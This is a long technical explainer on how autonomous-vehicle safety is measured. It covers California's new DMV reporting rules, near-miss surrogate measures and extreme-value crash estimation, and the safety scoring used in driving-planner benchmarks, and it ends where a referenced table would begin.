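- An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.
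- A braking event is a hard stop or slowdown by the driving system that exceeds a set threshold.
- A notice of noncompliance is the closest thing to a traffic ticket for a car without a driver. Police officers have been able to issue them since 1 July 2026.

Which of these a company must report depends on its permit. The adopted text is in two parts, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*:

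| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, only for cars that need a person ready to take over |
| Immobilizations | No | Monthly | Quarterly, only for cars that don't |
| Braking events | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Notices of noncompliance | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

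Every permit requires crash reports. The monthly reports became mandatory 120 days after the rules took effect, which puts the start in late August 2026.

The empty cell for braking is easy to overlook because the California DMV's public announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists hard braking among the new safety metrics without mentioning that it applies only to testing. A company must submit its braking events from the previous 12 months when it first applies to deploy, but it doesn't have to file regular braking reports once it has the permit. SFCTA had warned in 2025 that nobody could assess safety if companies reported braking while testing but not afterwards. It had also complained that the draft required no mileage reports from deployed fleets. The DMV added mileage reporting to the final rules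 but did not require regular braking reports after deployment.

The new measures may also miss rescues by test drivers. The old definition of a disengagement covered both failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety. System failures roughly replace the first, but nothing clearly replaces the second. Suppose a test driver brakes for a cyclist the car seems not to have noticed. The company must report this only if it regards the car's behaviour as a malfunction. The definition of a system failure includes "degraded or inhibited" performance, so a strict reader would probably report the incident, but a company could also say that nothing had broken. The incident isn't a braking event either, because those cover only braking by the driving system.

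The DMV closed one loophole by requiring companies to report every system failure, even if their simulations predict that the car would have stayed safe without a human takeover. But the companies still decide whether a system failure occurred.

The other two counts also have limits. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and city dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved. Many of those stops might not have counted as immobilizations, because the definition excludes a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives off by itself.

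A notice of noncompliance requires an officer to observe the violation. Waymo's school-bus passes in Austin show that many violations can occur with only a camera recording them. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the DMV relies on the company to forward it. According to the Assembly's paper, the rules specify no penalty for receiving a notice.

### Cruise and the cars behind it

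Braking is the new measure most like the conflict counts of the 1960s, in which observers watched for brake lights. Part of the case for using it comes from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which shut down its passenger service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

The federal regulator NHTSA separately investigated complaints that Cruise's cars braked hard when they shouldn't have, causing other vehicles to hit them from behind. It closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise issued a software recall to correct the problem.

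Most of the measures discussed so far would be poor at detecting this fault. People tend to blame the driver behind for a rear-end crash, so a tally of crashes by fault would favour Cruise. A disengagement count would not include the stops, because the software stayed in control. If the road ahead was clear, the car's time to collision with anything in front was infinite. Whether a needless hard stop caused a crash depended on whether somebody happened to be following closely. The stops would have been far more common than the crashes, so a regulator who received reports of them could have seen the pattern earlier.

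The Assembly's paper adds that 58 percent of the crashes that self-driving companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That figure doesn't by itself show that the cars brake badly, because a fleet that avoids most other kinds of crash will have a high share of rear-end collisions even if it brakes well. In the insurers' study, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars somewhat less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars.

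### Working the braking threshold

Under the adopted rule, a company must report braking by the driving system that meets all of these conditions:

- the car slows by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph);
- it brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds;
- the road has a posted speed limit of 35 mph or more.

At constant braking, the speed a car sheds is its deceleration multiplied by the time:

speed shed = deceleration × duration

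| Braking | Speed shed | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 m/s² for 0.5 s | 2.75 m/s | No, it sheds too little speed |
| 5.5 m/s² for 0.6 s | 3.3 m/s | Yes |
| 8 m/s² for 0.4 s | 3.2 m/s | No, it is too short |
| 8 m/s² for 0.5 s | 4 m/s | Yes |
| 4.9 m/s² for 4 s | 19.6 m/s | No, it is too gentle |

The 3 m/s condition matters only for braking between 5 and 6 m/s², because half a second of braking above 6 m/s² always slows the car by at least 3 m/s. In the last row, a car brakes from 44 mph to a standstill in four seconds and still stays just below the 5 m/s² limit.

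The 5 m/s² threshold is about 0.51 g, almost exactly the 100-Car study's guide to a near-crash. Waymo asked for 8 m/s², but the DMV refused, saying this would exclude many safety-relevant conflicts and make early warning signs harder to see. The two cars compared in the first section both braked at 7 m/s², so an 8 m/s² threshold would exclude both from the data, although one came within a metre of a crash.

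### When hard braking is the right response

Industry's main objection is that a hard stop may be what a good driver would do. If a child runs into the road, the car should brake as hard as it can, but that stop will count against it in a tally of braking events. The DMV partly agreed, and it restricted the reports to faster roads and adjusted the threshold to avoid over-reporting "benign safety maneuvers" that might mislead the public about how safe the cars are.

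The objection is right about any single event, and it also shows a danger in using the total as a target: a company could lower its count by making its cars brake more gently, even when they need to brake hard. Still, a car that often has to brake hard may be approaching hazards too fast or detecting them too late, even if each stop was correct at the time.

The reports contain enough detail to distinguish some of these cases. For each event, companies must give the type of object that triggered the braking (or state that the system recognised none), the distance to it and the closing speed. The distance and closing speed are enough to calculate time to collision and DRAC, the constant braking needed to avoid a crash. Suppose a car brakes at 6 m/s² for an object 40 metres ahead while closing on it at 5 m/s. Its time to collision is 8 seconds and its DRAC is only 0.3 m/s², so it is braking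 about twenty times harder than it seems to need to. The late-braking car in the earlier example needed nearly all of the braking it used. Many events with apparently excessive braking would suggest the kind of fault that NHTSA investigated at Cruise. A single event is weak evidence, because DRAC assumes that the object ahead keeps its speed. If the vehicle in front has just begun an emergency stop, the closing speed is still small, so DRAC is low even though hard braking is necessary.

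To spare companies manual work, the DMV dropped an earlier requirement that they explain each braking event in their permit applications, so analysts will have to infer the cause from these few fields. The required fields also don't cover the vehicle behind, which was the one in danger in the Cruise case.

### What escapes the count

Even during testing, a good deal of dangerous driving will produce no braking report:

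- **Swerves.** A car that avoids a pedestrian by steering sheds little speed, and the rule has no threshold for sideways acceleration.
- **Slow streets.** The 35 mph limit excludes most residential and downtown streets, where cars meet most of their pedestrians and cyclists and where many of Waymo's crashes happened.
- **Rescues by others.** If a self-driving car turns across traffic and the oncoming driver brakes hard, the only hard braking is in the other car.
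- **Failures to brake.** A car that never notices a hazard and misses it by luck has a clean record, while one that notices late and stops in time does not.

The DMV excluded slow streets because it reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision at higher speeds. This makes sense if the main concern is being hit from behind, but less sense if it is the safety of pedestrians. The exclusion would also have left out much of Cruise's driving, since most streets in San Francisco have limits below 35 mph.

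It also makes the braking rate hard to calculate. Companies report their total test miles for each vehicle and type of permit, but not how many of those miles were on roads posted at 35 mph or more. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles and report 50 braking events. If the first drove 80 percent of its miles on those faster roads and the second drove 10 percent, their rates per thousand miles on those roads would be about 0.6 and 5, but their published totals would be identical. SFCTA had asked for mileage by place, road type and time of day, which would have solved this.

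There is also no human figure to compare the rates with. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, complained that the state was collecting harsh-braking counts from self-driving trucks without a baseline from human-driven trucks. That is a fair criticism of any claim that a fleet brakes too often, but it matters less for spotting a sudden rise after a software update, because the fleet can be compared with its own record.

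The rules don't specify how many hard-braking events would be too many. Setting a limit would require knowing how the number of these events relates to the number of crashes. If the DMV finds an "unreasonable risk", it can now shrink a company's fleet, hours or operating area instead of suspending its permit. Inside Global Tech (2026) notes that the regulations don't define "unreasonable risk".

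## Whether near misses predict crashes: tests on recorded driving

To test whether more near misses, such as hard braking, mean more crashes, researchers need recordings of enough driving to include real crashes. Recordings of human drivers show that near misses help identify who is likely to crash and under what conditions. Attempts to estimate crash rates from near misses have worked in some cases and failed badly in others.

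### Near-crashes and crashes in the 100-Car study

Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, set two conditions for using near-crashes as a surrogate for crashes. The two must have the same or similar causes, and settings with more of one must also have more of the other. They tested both conditions on the 100-Car study, which used cameras and radar to record about 250 American drivers for roughly a year. VTTI, the Virginia Tech institute that ran the study, counts 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 milder incidents. A crash was any contact, at any speed, that measurably transferred energy. A near-crash was an event in which somebody had to brake or swerve almost as hard as the vehicle could.

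Drivers' crash frequency was 23 percent higher for each additional near-crash, so a driver with five more near-crashes than another would be expected to crash nearly three times as often. People who drive more tend to have more near-crashes and more crashes, which may explain part of the link.

The number of crashes per near-crash was less stable. Guo and colleagues found that it changed with traffic density, road surface condition and whether the road was straight or curved. A self-driving fleet that moves to busier streets could therefore keep the same near-crash rate while its crash rate changes. They found no significant difference by weather, lighting, or driver age or gender, though with so few crashes they could have missed one.

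Pooling near-crashes with crashes also made every risk factor look less dangerous than it did with crashes alone. Suppose drowsiness makes crashes four times as likely but near-crashes only twice as likely, and there are normally ten near-crashes for every crash. Drowsy drivers would then have 24 pooled events for every 11 among alert drivers, a ratio of 2.2. Guo and colleagues treat such results as lower bounds, which are enough to identify what makes driving dangerous but not to predict how many crashes a vehicle will have. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which tests hard braking as a sign of dangerous road segments, similarly notes that a surrogate's validity depends on what it is used for.

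One way to deal with an unstable ratio is to model it. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* uses an event's circumstances to estimate the chance that it becomes a crash. Its predictions matched the observed crashes reasonably well, but the data included only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes.

A more basic objection is that near-crashes and crashes may have different causes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, all 377 drivers in near-crashes reacted, but only 5 of the 14 drivers in crashes did. This difference is partly due to the definition of a near-crash, which requires an evasive manoeuvre. Guo and colleagues reply that a driver's reaction determines how an event ends but, unlike fatigue or ice, is not a risk factor. They also found no contributing factor that appeared only in crashes.

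That reply works for studying what gets people into danger. It is weaker for testing a learned controller, because the test should also measure whether the controller notices an obstacle and reacts. Measures of closeness help here because they capture a close pass whether or not anybody reacted.

### Six measures on the same conflicts

Lu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, compared six measures on 85 rear-end conflicts from the 100-Car study. They classed 28 conflicts as high-risk and 57 as lower-risk, based on how hard and how suddenly the driver braked. They then tuned each measure to flag all 28 high-risk conflicts.

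Two of the measures were time to collision (TTC) and DRAC, the constant braking needed to avoid a crash. The probabilistic risk field (S-PDRF) estimates the chance that two vehicles will overlap if the one ahead speeds up or slows down at random. PICUD is the distance that would remain between the vehicles if both braked to a stop. The two "fuzzy" measures grade a gap from safe to unsafe. PFS covers the case where the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, and CFS covers the case where it holds its speed.

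| | False alarms, out of 57 | Mean warning time | Effect of sensor error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 50 | 5.2 s | 0.019 | 0.2 ms |
| S-PDRF | 50 | 6.7 s | 0.004 | 3,226 ms |
| DRAC | 52 | 8.8 s | 0.016 | 0.6 ms |
| CFS | 53 | 10.9 s | 0.009 | 83 ms |
| PFS | 54 | 14.6 s | 0.006 | 297 ms |
| PICUD | 55 | 14.0 s | 0.008 | 25 ms |

The sensor column shows how much an accuracy score changed, on average, after the researchers added errors to the relative speed, so lower is better. The warning times are useful only for ranking, because the warning time for a near miss runs to the end of the recording.

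No measure did well on every criterion. TTC was the fastest to compute and tied for the fewest false alarms, but it gave the shortest warnings and was most affected by sensor error. The risk field was least affected by sensor error but took about 14,000 times as long to compute as TTC. The measures that assume the lead vehicle will brake gave the earliest warnings and the most false alarms.

Even the best measures raised many false alarms. Only 36 percent of the conflicts they flagged were high-risk, compared with 33 percent of all 85 conflicts. Many of these false alarms come from the requirement to catch every high-risk conflict. In one such conflict, two cars travelled fast and close together at almost the same speed, a situation that TTC and DRAC barely register. To catch it, Lu and colleagues had to raise the TTC threshold to 4.5 seconds, from the customary 1.5 to 3 seconds, and lower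 the DRAC threshold to 0.35 m/s², far gentler than ordinary braking.

Only one of the 85 conflicts was a crash, so the comparison shows how well the measures agree with how drivers braked but gives almost no evidence about whether they predict crashes.

### Learning what normal spacing looks like

A fixed formula applies the same threshold everywhere, although a six-metre gap is ordinary in a queue and alarming on a motorway. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, tried to solve this by learning what gap is normal in each situation. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026 as *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*. The method, GSSM for short, works as follows:

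1. The researchers give a neural network recordings of ordinary traffic, without labelling any moment as safe or dangerous.
2. For each pair of road users, the network receives the context, such as their speeds and directions. Versions with more data can add recent movements, weather or lighting.
3. The network outputs a probability distribution for the spacing between the two, in whatever direction they lie from each other. It uses a lognormal distribution, which allows only positive distances.
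4. The actual spacing is then a point on that distribution. F is the share of normal spacings in the same context that are even shorter.
5. A formula from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, turns F into a risk score.

The last step asks how many encounters in the same context there could be before one of them was probably closer than this one. The chance that none of n encounters is closer is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting it to one half gives

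n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − F)

and the score is the logarithm of n. A perfectly typical spacing has F = 0.5, so n is 1 and the score is 0.

Suppose the normal spacing has a median of 20 metres on a fast road and 5 metres in a queue, with the same relative spread (0.4 on the logarithmic scale). On the fast road, only 0.13 percent of normal gaps are shorter than six metres, so a six-metre gap has an n of about 530 and a score of 2.7. In the queue, the same gap is longer than average and the score is slightly negative.

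Jiao and colleagues tested the method on 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes that they reconstructed from SHRP 2, a much larger successor to the 100-Car study. They compared it with existing surrogate measures that can also handle movement in two dimensions, including a two-dimensional version of TTC.

They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, and recall is the share of dangerous cases that trigger an alarm. A more sensitive threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the area summarises this trade-off across all thresholds, with 1 being perfect. The basic version of GSSM, which uses only the road users' motion at a single instant, scored 0.9 and gave a median warning of 2.6 seconds. In rear-end, merging and crossing situations, it was more accurate than the baselines and gave earlier warnings. Adding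 more context improved it further.

If 2.6 seconds remain before impact, a driver who takes one second to react has 1.6 seconds left to brake. Braking at 7 m/s² for that long cuts the car's speed by about 11 m/s, enough to prevent many urban crashes.

This is good evidence that a measure can detect danger without any crashes in its training data. It is weaker evidence about detecting crashes, because they make up only 4 percent of the test events. A measure that missed all 110 crashes could still detect 96 percent of the events.

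The precision would also be much lower in everyday use, because every test recording contains a dangerous event and almost no ordinary driving does. For example, a detector might catch 90 percent of dangerous moments and raise a false alarm in 10 percent of safe ones. If half of all moments were dangerous, 90 percent of its alarms would be genuine, but that share would fall below 1 percent if only one moment in a thousand were dangerous.

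The method also measures danger by how unusual the driving is. If most drivers on a road follow too closely, the network learns that this is normal and gives it a low score. It may also give high scores to driving software that keeps unusual but safe distances. GSSM did poorly on a set of simulated accidents.

### Extrapolating from the closest calls to crashes

GSSM ranks moments by risk but doesn't predict how many crashes a driver or a junction will have. Extreme value theory can, at least in principle. Civil engineers were the first to use it, for problems such as designing a sea wall to hold for a hundred years from only ten years of sea-level records. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) applies the same reasoning to traffic, using close calls to estimate how often crashes will happen.

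The block maxima method divides the recording into equal blocks, such as hours or months, and keeps only the most extreme value from each. For TTC, the most extreme value is the lowest. Since the theory deals with maxima, analysts put a minus sign in front of TTC, so that a close call at 0.5 seconds becomes −0.5 and a crash is 0. With large enough blocks, the maxima approximately follow a generalised extreme value distribution, much as averages of many measurements follow a bell curve. The chance that a block's maximum stays below z is

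G(z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

where μ is the location (roughly, a typical block maximum), σ the scale, or spread, and ξ the shape, which determines how quickly the tail dies away. With a shape of zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(z − μ)/σ)). If the shape is negative, the tail ends at a definite point, and more extreme values are impossible. The chance of a crash in a block is 1 − G(0).

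Suppose the blocks are months at a junction, the location is −1.5 seconds and the scale is 0.3 seconds. The closest call in a typical month then has a TTC of about 1.5 seconds. A crash, at zero, lies (0 + 1.5)/0.3 = 5 scale units beyond the location. With a shape of zero, the monthly crash chance is 1 − exp(−e⁻⁵) = 0.67 percent. With a shape of −0.1, the term in square brackets is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.001, so the chance is 0.10 percent. With a shape of −0.2, the term is zero and so is the chance.

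| Shape | Months with a TTC below 1 s | Crash chance per month | Average time between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 1.7% | 5 years |
| 0 | 17% | 0.67% | 12 years |
| −0.1 | 15% | 0.10% | 85 years |
| −0.2 | 12% | 0 | Never |

The second column shows why the shape is hard to determine. After 100 months, the four shapes predict 19, 17, 15 and 12 months with a TTC below one second, but chance alone would typically move any of these counts by about four. So the data can't distinguish well between a shape that implies a crash every 12 years and one that implies no crashes ever. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025), which uses traffic-signal cycles as blocks, also warns that the shape is hard to estimate accurately.

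### How the predictions compared with real crashes

In *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud applied this method to rear-end events in the 100-Car study. Only 29 of the 384 near-crashes had radar signals good enough to give a minimum TTC. The fitted location was −1.21 seconds, the scale 0.21 and the shape −0.096, which imply a crash probability of about 0.02 percent per event. At that rate, the 398 near-crashes and crashes would include roughly 0.09 expected crashes, whereas the study recorded 14.

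The discrepancy arose because the two groups of events came from different kinds of traffic. All but two of the crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic, while the near-crashes with usable radar happened at higher speeds. Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, call the discrepancy severe and conclude that these rear-end crashes have little relevance for improving safety. Even so, an analyst who had seen only the near-crashes would have underestimated the number of crashes by a factor of about 150, and the narrow confidence interval (0.07 to 0.09) would not have revealed the error.

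Jonasson and colleagues also describe two studies with more encouraging results. In one, 43 drivers made 117 trips in instrumented cars along a 2.3-mile stretch of road. Researchers used how close the drivers came to the edge of the road to predict 12 road departures a year, and the stretch averaged 1.8 road-departure crashes a year. A car can leave the road without crashing, so the figures are compatible, but they do little to confirm the prediction. In the other, researchers at Purdue University watched traffic at signalised junctions for eight hours and compared their predictions with four years of right-angle collisions. The model predicted 387 collisions at one of the 12 sites, a value so extreme that the researchers left it off a chart whose scale ended at 50.

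Crash estimates also depend on how closeness is measured. Åsljung compared measures of closeness to the collision itself, such as time to collision (TTC), with measures of closeness to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable, and found that the second kind gave much more credible crash estimates. One measure of the second kind, the brake threat number, divides the braking a vehicle needs by the most it can deliver, so at 1 the driver can no longer avoid a crash by braking.

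For a car that can brake at 7 m/s², a TTC of one second gives a brake threat number of 0.14 at a closing speed of 2 m/s and 1.4 at 20 m/s. Braking can prevent the crash only in the first case, but an analysis based on TTC rates both cases as equally close to a collision.

Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, tested the more promising kind of measure on 250,000 kilometres of human driving and found the estimates reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. But there were two defensible ways to fit the model, and the one that relied on a few of the most extreme events made the drivers look significantly safer than average. The researchers attributed this to the drivers being trained test drivers. That may well be right, but the drivers would also have looked safer if the model had underestimated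 the risk.

### Choosing a threshold

Critics also object that thresholds are arbitrary. The peak-over-threshold method, the main alternative to block maxima, keeps every event beyond a chosen limit and fits a distribution to how far each one exceeds it. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses this method with negated TTC. A limit that is too lenient biases the estimate by including ordinary interactions, which may be unrelated to crashes, while one that is too strict leaves too few events for a reliable estimate.

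*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) prefers block maxima because they avoid subjective thresholds. But someone still has to choose the block size, and Åsljung notes that this involves the same trade-off between bias and reliability as choosing a threshold.

It is better to estimate the threshold along with the rest of the model. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) does this for three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, by fitting one distribution to ordinary conflicts and another to extreme ones and estimating the boundary between them from the data. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) instead weighs several criteria to choose a threshold for field data from Volvo cars. These methods keep analysts from picking the threshold that gives the answer they want.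 But the tail is still hard to estimate from a small sample, so analysts should still report how much the predicted crash rate changes under other reasonable thresholds.

### Severity and faster reactions

Like TTC, most surrogate measures ignore how severe a collision would be. One remedy is to weight each event by the energy of the possible collision, as the full version of the risk field does. A collision at 20 m/s has 16 times the energy of one at 5 m/s, so a few fast close calls could outweigh many slow ones.

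Whether near misses are informative also depends on crash severity. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, 2026) describes a study in which researchers rated 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes by severity and compared them with crashes. They found near-crashes useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity, but concluded that their validity for extreme crashes still needs work. Near misses are therefore least proven as predictors of fatal crashes, for which crash counts are also least informative.

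Thresholds based on human driving are also a problem for self-driving cars, which may react faster than people. Suppose a car is 12 metres behind another, closing at 10 m/s, and can brake at 7 m/s². It needs 7.1 metres to shed the excess speed, which leaves 4.9 metres, or about half a second, in which to react. At the same time to collision (TTC) of 1.2 seconds, a person who takes one second to react will crash, while a computer that takes 0.2 seconds will avoid a crash with nearly three metres to spare.

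Measures based on physical limits avoid some of this difficulty. One is the brake threat number, which depends on how hard the car can brake. Morando, in *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, considers it suitable for comparing automated and manual driving. The result still depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. In Morando's analysis, adaptive cruise control came out riskier than the human drivers, contrary to the general expectation, because those drivers were unusually cautious.

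Researchers can also test a measure by working backwards from recorded trajectories. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, find the moment after which no braking or steering would have avoided a crash, given what the other vehicles did. A good measure should raise an alarm before then. This method requires no assumption about reaction times, but it does require assuming that the other drivers would not have responded to an evasive move. In simulated traffic, a measure based on the worst that other drivers might do detected the largest number of dangerous moments, and one based on them holding their speed and heading was the most accurate overall.

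Individual cases in Yan, Feng and colleagues' *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data* show how such assumptions fail. The worst-case measure raised a false alarm during a normal overtaking manoeuvre. In another case, a car cut in from the next lane and caused a crash. Because the two cars were not yet in the same lane when the crash became unavoidable, TTC gave no warning at that point. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, criticise TTC more generally for treating a two-dimensional problem as one-dimensional.

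A near-miss threshold that suits a self-driving car's fast reactions may be too lenient for the driver behind, who needs a second or so to respond to late braking.

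## Driving software in simulation: four planners ranked two ways

Recorded traffic contains few crashes, and nobody can replay a close call with a different driver. Simulation removes both limits, because crashes hurt no one and developers can run several planners (the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path and speed) through the same scene. The simulator also has every vehicle's exact position, so evaluators could measure safety margins far more precisely than on a road. The main benchmarks nonetheless score how close a car came to crashing only as pass or fail, or leave it out.

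Some of these tests are closed-loop, meaning the simulated car carries out the plan and the planner then plans again from the new situation, often ten times a second. In open-loop tests, the planner works from a recording, so its choices don't affect what it receives next.

### Three scoring formulas

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It scores each scenario as

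score = no collision × on the road × right direction × some progress × (5 · TTC + 5 · progress + 4 · speed limit + 2 · comfort) / 16

Every term lies between 0 and 1. The collision term is 0 if the car is at fault for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, which makes the whole score 0. Hitting a single object such as a traffic cone halves the score. The time-to-collision (TTC) term is either 0 or 1, and *Driving is a Game* (2025) gives the threshold as 0.95 seconds.

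NAVSIM is cheaper to run. The planner receives real sensor data and produces one four-second plan, and a simple simulation carries it out while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The formula in *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, is

score = no collision × on the road × (5 · progress + 5 · TTC + 2 · comfort) / 12

TTC is again scored as pass or fail. *CodeWAM* (2026) describes the same rules as still in use. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), a second version of NAVSIM adds terms for traffic lights and wrong-way driving but keeps the pass-or-fail TTC term.

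Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, list penalties of 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The score doesn't depend on how close the car came to anyone it didn't hit.

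The table applies the three formulas to runs that are perfect in every other respect.

| | nuPlan | NAVSIM | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide margin throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest TTC just above the limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest TTC just below the limit | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1 |
| At fault for hitting a car | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| At fault for hitting a pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In nuPlan, reducing the lowest time to collision (TTC) from 5 seconds to 0.96 doesn't affect the score, but reducing it to 0.94 lowers the score by almost a third. The limit is also lenient. A car passes if it is 0.96 seconds from a vehicle ahead and closing at 10 m/s, even though it must brake at 5.2 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is harder than the threshold in California's new braking reports.

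*nuPlan-R* (2025), a version of nuPlan with more realistic traffic, adds a success rate that counts every run with a score above zero as a success, even if it fails the time-to-collision (TTC) test.

A pass-or-fail term also stops being useful once nearly every planner passes. The eight planners that Wang and colleagues compared averaged 97.8 to 99.5 percent on NAVSIM's collision term and 92.9 to 97.2 percent on its TTC term. When the researchers dropped TTC and comfort from the formula, its rank correlation with Bench2Drive's driving score stayed at 0.90. This result is weak evidence about whether TTC matters for safety, because Bench2Drive's score doesn't measure how close the car comes to a collision.

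NAVSIM's choice of test scenes makes the problem worse. To remove faulty recordings, its developers excluded scenes in which the human driver's path scored below 0.8. A path that fails the TTC test can score at most 7/12, or 0.58, so the filter also removes every scene in which the human driver came too close to someone by NAVSIM's definition. This is why the human drivers pass the TTC test in 100 percent of the remaining scenes.

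Developers now train planners directly on such scores. *CaRL* (2025) reports a planner trained with a reward that followed the trade-offs in nuPlan's scoring formula. The planner scored 93.87 out of 100 and was the first purely learned one to beat the leading rule-based planner in both replayed traffic and traffic that reacts to the planner's car. A planner that maximises this score gains nothing by staying three seconds behind the car ahead instead of one.

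### A car that never moves

In simulation, a policy can bring the collision rate to zero by staying still, as Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*. Partly for this reason, their challenge scores the realism of simulated road users, which developers need for testing their planners, rather than just counting collisions. It compares nine features of the simulated traffic, including time to collision (TTC) and collisions, with recorded traffic. A simulation with no close calls would be unrealistic.

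Planner benchmarks need some other way to keep a car from scoring well by staying still. In nuPlan, a car that makes too little progress scores zero. NAVSIM has no such rule. A car that starts at rest and stays there can pass the collision, road, TTC and comfort tests, since being hit while stationary doesn't count against it. It would score up to 7/12, the same as a car that makes full progress but comes too close to somebody.

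Bench2Drive's separate comfort score has the same fault. It divides each run into one-second pieces and reports the share without harsh movements, so every second a car spends stuck counts as comfortable. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between comfort and time spent stationary across eight planners. When they scored comfort per metre driven and fixed several errors in the code, the correlation fell to 0.06.

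### Scoring how close a run came to danger

*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes FutureRisk, a score from 0 to 1, with higher meaning riskier, that is meant to separate runs with the same collision result. The score is calculated retrospectively from the paths that the car and everyone around it actually followed over four seconds, and it measures how near they came to trouble.

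For each other road user, the method works as follows:

1. A formula gives the time the car needs to stay safe: a reaction time, plus the closing speed divided by the available braking, plus a small allowance for uncertainty.
2. A neural network adjusts that time to the situation. It can at most halve or double the typical value, and it also estimates how uncertain the value is.
3. Another part of the network estimates how likely a critical event is by each moment in the four seconds. A critical event is a collision or an unusually hard evasive manoeuvre by either party.
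4. The risk is roughly the chance that the critical event comes sooner than the required time.

With a one-second reaction time, a closing speed of 10 m/s and braking of 7 m/s², the formula in the first step gives about 2.4 seconds before the allowance. The network can adjust this to between 1.2 and 4.9 seconds.

The fourth step divides the four seconds into 20 intervals and adds up

risk from one road user = Σ wₖ × Fₖ

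where wₖ is the chance that the required time falls in interval k and Fₖ is the chance of a critical event by the end of it. (One more term covers required times longer than four seconds.) Suppose the required time has a 70 percent chance of being under two seconds and a 30 percent chance of being between two and four, while the chance of a critical event is 10 percent by two seconds and 50 percent by four. With just these two intervals, the risk is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22.

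A final learned correction can raise or lower the odds by a factor of up to about seven. The method then combines the risks R₁ to R_J from all J road users:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − R_J)

This is the chance that at least one road user causes trouble, if their risks are independent. It grows with the number of road users (ten cars with a risk of 0.05 each give a combined risk of 0.40), so Luo and colleagues compare runs only when the surrounding traffic is the same.

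They present the score as based on physics and attribute about 70 percent of it to the physical formula. This overstates the formula's share, because the figure compares the final correction with the estimate before it, and that estimate already includes the network's adjustment of the required time and its learned timing of critical events.

The definition of a critical event is also relative. The threshold for an evasive manoeuvre is the 95th percentile of braking and swerving for that type of encounter in the same data set, so more reckless driving in the data raises the threshold. The measure whose normal spacing was learned from human driving has the same weakness.

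### Agreement with collision labels

Luo and colleagues trained and tested the score on 8,279 four-second clips from DeepAccident, a set of simulated accidents and other encounters. About a fifth of the clips end in a collision. The team set aside 1,656 clips for the test.

They measured agreement with the collision labels by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of collisions that a score correctly flags against the share of collision-free runs it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold varies. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen run with a collision gets a higher score than a randomly chosen run without one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

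The table also shows how well each measure ranks the 6,630 runs without a collision. It gives the rank correlation between each measure and the hardest braking or swerving by either party. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means the same order.

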